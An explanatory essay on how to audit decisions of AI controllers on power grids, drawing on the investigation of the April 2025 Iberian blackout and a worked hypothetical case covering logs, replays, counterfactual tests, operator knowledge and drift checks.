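Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, after a rapid rise in voltage set off a cascade of generator disconnections. The investigators did not name AI among the causes. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of experts led by two people from grid operators that the blackout had not affected (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*). The panel established the facts before looking for causes, which makes it harder to select facts that fit a theory. Its factual report of October 2025 contained no analysis, root causes or recommendations, as Gouverneur (2025) told a workshop in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*.

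The panel also left liability to national authorities, according to its slides in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). In December 2026, Spain's regulator was still preparing to send out the first penalties, for minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

*Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by Spain's transmission operator, Red Eléctrica, is the most detailed account of the decisions people made in the control room. It gives the time, purpose and side effects of each action. When power began to oscillate at 12:03, operators connected more lines and cut exports to France by 800 megawatts. This calmed the oscillation but tended to raise the voltage. After 12:22 they chose a gas-fired plant that could help control voltage, but it needed an hour and a half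 to start. An audit of an AI controller needs the same detail, but from an independent author. Red Eléctrica was describing its own conduct, and the regulator has opened a penalty case against its parent company.

### An invented case and the record it needs

In a hypothetical case, a controller uses a neural network to propose actions, simulates each one and ranks them by the highest line loading that would result. At 18:02 line 7 is overloaded, and the controller recommends splitting substation 4. The operator approves at 18:03:58, and the control system sends the command seven seconds later. Ten minutes after that, a relay disconnects line 9 and a district loses power.

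| Record | Content in the invented case | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements and state estimate | Every meter reading, and the grid state that software calculated from them | Nobody can tell a bad input from a bad decision |
| Grid model | Connections, line limits and outages at 18:02 | Later calculations may describe a different grid |
| Software version and random seed | Network parameters, solver, settings and seed | A replay may test a different controller |
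| Options ranked | Split, redispatch and doing nothing, with predicted loadings | The auditor has to guess what the controller rejected |
| Explanation shown | The exact screen, including text and figures | The auditor has to guess what the operator saw |
| Approval and its time | The operator's login, 18:03:58 | A human decision looks the same as an automatic one |
| Command sent | The switches to move, and the substation's confirmation | The action may differ from the approved plan |

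ENTSO-E's investigators can already request much of the evidence they would need when an ordinary incident occurs. A consultation draft of ENTSO-E's *Incident Classification Scale Methodology* (2025) lists forecasts and security analyses from before the event, snapshots of the grid, recordings from protection equipment, operators' logs, and all automatic and manual defence actions. For an AI decision, investigators also need the software version, the rejected options and the explanation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for developers of AI agents to log inputs, tool calls, outcomes, rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025) adds that when several language-model agents work together, the log should include each agent's model version and the files they pass to each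 other.

Separate logs have limited use if nobody can match their entries. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) therefore recommends a single recoverable chain from the user's request to the final action. In practice, every record in the table could carry the same decision number.

The auditor must also be able to rule out later changes, because a log that anyone can edit is not evidence, as *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, points out. One common protection gives each entry a code

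hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

where H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if one character changes. Each code depends on the one before it, so editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. If the company deposits the latest code with its regulator every day, it cannot secretly recalculate the chain. The codes show that nobody changed an entry after the deposit, but not that the entry was true to begin with.

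Storage is a minor obstacle. A snapshot of 5,000 measurements takes about 40 kilobytes, so saving one every five minutes requires roughly 4 gigabytes a year.

### Was the input right?

The auditor starts with the state estimate, the set of voltages and flows that best fits the meter readings. The estimated flow on line 7 was 208 megawatts against a limit of 200, a loading of 1.04, but the line's own meter showed 218. The auditor traces the gap to a factory whose meter had been stuck at 20 megawatts since 17:33:50. A separate billing meter shows that the factory was using 60 megawatts.

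This proves that the controller used incorrect information about the grid, but not yet that the error affected the recommendation, which might have been the same with the correct reading.

Ordinary control-room measurements, which arrive every few seconds, were enough because the overload lasted ten minutes. They would not have been enough if line 9 had tripped within a second of the switching. During the Iberian blackout, many events happened so quickly that the panel could not determine their exact order, partly because not all the data came from accurately synchronised clocks. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel on this, and on several generator trips whose cause the panel could not identify because the owners said they had no fault recordings. The trade publication Digital Substation adds that there were too few phasor measurement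 units, which take many precisely timed measurements per second, to reconstruct the earlier oscillations fully.

No explanation method can replace missing data. "Some data simply doesn't exist," one of the panel's leaders told the news agency Lusa (2025). An auditor without the necessary data has to leave the question open, even if a language model generates a plausible sequence of events.

### Does a replay give the same action?

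To replay the decision, the auditor loads the saved grid state, grid model, software and seed into an isolated copy of the controller. If the copy recommends the split again, with the same predicted loadings, the record is probably complete and the saved version is probably the one that ran. A match does not show that the recommendation was good, because a faulty controller would repeat its mistake.

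A rerun can differ from the original decision for harmless reasons. Some policies choose partly at random, so if a policy gives one action a probability of 60%, a rerun without the original random seed will choose that action only 60% of the time. A controller that searches for a fixed time will simulate more options on a faster computer, so the record should include how many it simulated. Small rounding differences between processors can also reverse the ranking of two nearly equal options.

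Updates are a more serious problem. If the company has retrained the network since the event and kept only the new parameters, running it again is, as *NovaFabric* puts it, a new experiment. The company can prevent this by archiving every version it uses. It may not be able to do so for a language model that runs on a supplier's computers, because suppliers update such models without notice. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes this problem for trading agents.

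Even an unchanged language model can respond differently on a rerun. In an example from *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a model checked the same synthetic trade record three times and found a negative price. It quarantined the record each time, but only in the first run did it also call a tool that alerts a person. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference. In a control room, two runs could likewise recommend the same split even though only one had tested it for N-1 security.

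The auditor can replay the decision in two steps. First, the auditor feeds the language model's stored answers into the rest of the software and checks that they lead to the same command. This tests the ordinary software exactly, but not the model. Then, if the same version of the model still exists, the auditor runs it many times and counts how often it makes the same tool calls and reaches the same result. Nineteen matches in 20 runs would suggest that the original answer was typical, but would not explain why the model gave it.

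### Which inputs mattered?

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. The auditor needs a method that explains a single action. Suppose Shapley values for the neural network attribute its proposal of the split mostly to the loading of line 7 and hardly at all to the factory's demand. The factory's stuck meter could still have affected the decision, because the Shapley values cover only how the network chose its shortlist, and the simulation that ranked the shortlist also used the meter's reading.

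A better test changes one input and reruns the whole controller. *DNative-Twin* (2026) proposes this kind of replay for AI agents in general, with controlled changes to a synchronised copy of the original state. In the invented case, the auditor corrects the factory's demand from 20 to 60 megawatts, keeps the other inputs the same and lets the solver recalculate all the flows.

| Option | Lines 7 and 9, as recorded | Lines 7 and 9, with the correct demand |
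|---|---|---|
| Split substation 4 | 0.82 and 0.90 | 0.84 and 1.05 |
| Redispatch 60 megawatts | 0.92 and 0.62 | 0.97 and 0.67 |
| Do nothing | 1.04 and 0.60 | 1.09 and 0.65 |

The split sends three quarters of the factory's missing 40 megawatts over line 9, raising that line's flow from 180 to 210 megawatts. With this higher flow, the controller ranks redispatch first, so the wrong reading changed its recommendation.

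The reading may not be the only cause. Investigators should also ask why the software accepted a value that had not changed for half an hour, and whether the relay on line 9 tripped too early. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the Iberian panel found some generators had disconnected at voltages below the required thresholds. An investigation limited to the AI would miss such a fault.

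### Would a feasible alternative have avoided the trip?

Judging by the same table, redispatch would have kept both lines within their limits. But a generator that can change its output by 10 megawatts a minute needs six minutes to move 60 megawatts, and line 7 would have stayed overloaded for part of that time. The auditor has to simulate those minutes, including the relay on line 7, and check that the power stations had enough spare capacity. If redispatch passes both checks, the company could have avoided this trip. Choosing the split may still have been reasonable, because it looked slightly better on the figures available at 18:02, at 0.90 against 0.92 for redispatch.

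The Iberian panel ran simulations of this kind. Power Magazine reports that larger reserves for voltage control could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, which spinning machines provide, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. The second result is equally useful because it rules out a plausible remedy.

What operators could have done also depends on how much time they had. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, according to the panel's slides. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time. A solver that ignored the switching time would list the unconnected reactors as an available remedy.

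All these simulations need a model of the grid as it was at the time, which is hard to assemble later from several companies' files. The panel therefore recommends a standard procedure for saving a common grid model immediately after a major event.

### What did the operator know?

The saved screen shows that the operator could have read this text: "Line 7 is overloaded (1.04). Splitting substation 4 lowers it to 0.82. Line 9 rises to 0.90." The text did not mention the factory, although the alarm system had reported at 18:03:50, eight seconds before the approval, that the factory's reading was stuck.

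An operator who approved the AI's plan eight seconds after an alarm, according to the logs, may not have known about the alarm. If the clocks of the alarm system and the control system differ by ten seconds, the operator may have approved the plan before the alarm appeared. Even if the alarm came first, it may have been one of dozens. The logs can prove what was on the screen but not what the operator noticed, so the auditor should interview the operator soon, before other people's accounts influence the operator's memory.

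Voice recordings can help too, though people may disagree about what they mean. Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) reports that technicians discussed voltage problems in calls from January 2025 onwards. Red Eléctrica replied that the recordings were being misread, according to inspain.news' *Spain blackout audios raise fresh questions over what was known*. An auditor needs the complete recordings and the grid measurements from the same minutes to judge such a dispute.

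An explanation generated after the event is not evidence of what the operator knew at the time. Suppose an analyst prompts a language model a month later to explain why the controller chose the split, and the model generates the answer that the controller accepted a high risk on line 9. That answer may draw on the trip report, which is among the model's documents, whereas the operator had a predicted loading of 0.90. Recomputed Shapley values can also differ from the original ones if the analyst uses different background states. Later analysis is still useful for finding faults in the controller, as long as the audit file records the date and settings of each explanation and keeps the operator's original screen separate.

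### When a supplier keeps the model secret

A supplier may refuse to hand over a controller's parameters or training data. Investigators of the Iberian blackout had similar trouble getting measurements. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E asked the Spanish government for help in *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), because generators and distribution companies were reluctant to share data they considered confidential. ENTSO-E promised to keep the data confidential and use them only for the investigation. Gouverneur reports that the delays set back the panel's original timetable and that some information was still missing in October. Some companies also helped voluntarily; pv magazine mentions aggregate data from two makers of solar inverters.

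The panel now wants a permanent framework for sharing data, so that investigators do not have to negotiate access after each event. It also wants companies to practise delivering standardised data within 24 hours. Its recommendations are voluntary, but a grid company can write similar terms into its contract with an AI supplier. Those terms would require the supplier to keep every version of the system that the company has used and to run each one on inputs the auditor chooses, with the auditor present.

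Most of the tests in the invented case could still be run on these terms, with the parameters kept secret. The replay, the test with corrected demand and Shapley values estimated from inputs and outputs do not require access to the parameters, but gradient scores do. If the supplier runs the tests alone and sends only a summary, the evidence is much weaker, because the supplier has an interest in the result.

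### Auditing the whole controller

An investigation of one trip cannot show how often the controller makes such mistakes. To estimate that, an auditor can draw past decisions at random, replay them and check the results with a solver. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* suggests reporting how often replays match the original decisions and why the others differ.

If none of n randomly drawn decisions contains a fault, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. For 300 decisions, that is 1%. But if only one decision in 100 involves an overloaded line, the sample will include about three of them, too few to judge the situations that matter most. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample of stressed states. Because of the stuck meter, the auditor could also search the log for every other decision that relied on a reading that had stopped changing.

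Drift checks look for changes since validation, either in the grid or in the controller. One common measure for the grid is the population stability index,

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of training states in band i and qᵢ is the share today. Suppose the highest line loading was below 0.8 in 90% of training states, between 0.8 and 0.95 in 8%, and above 0.95 in 2%. This winter the shares are 80%, 14% and 6%. The index is 0.09, and analysts often treat anything under 0.1 as stable. Yet the most dangerous states have become three times as common, so the auditor should look at each band as well as the total.

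The company can detect changes in the controller by running every new version on a fixed set of grid states. If a retrained network chooses a different action in 40 of 1,000 states, engineers can examine those 40 before installing it. If the controller is a language model on a supplier's computers, running the same set every day can reveal an unannounced update, provided the company knows how much the answers vary when the model hasn't changed.

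Past decisions include few rare events, so the auditor has to run those tests in simulation, for example by adding a second outage, a stuck meter or a delayed command to stressed states from the log. Minor incidents on the real grid are another source of test cases. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, two railway transformers tripped after a rise in voltage. Red Eléctrica later called this a possible prelude to what could have happened at other substations. The panel recommends routine checks after every unexpected generator trip in normal operation. A grid company could also run a check whenever its controller makes a surprising recommendation, even if the operator rejects it and it therefore causes no outage.
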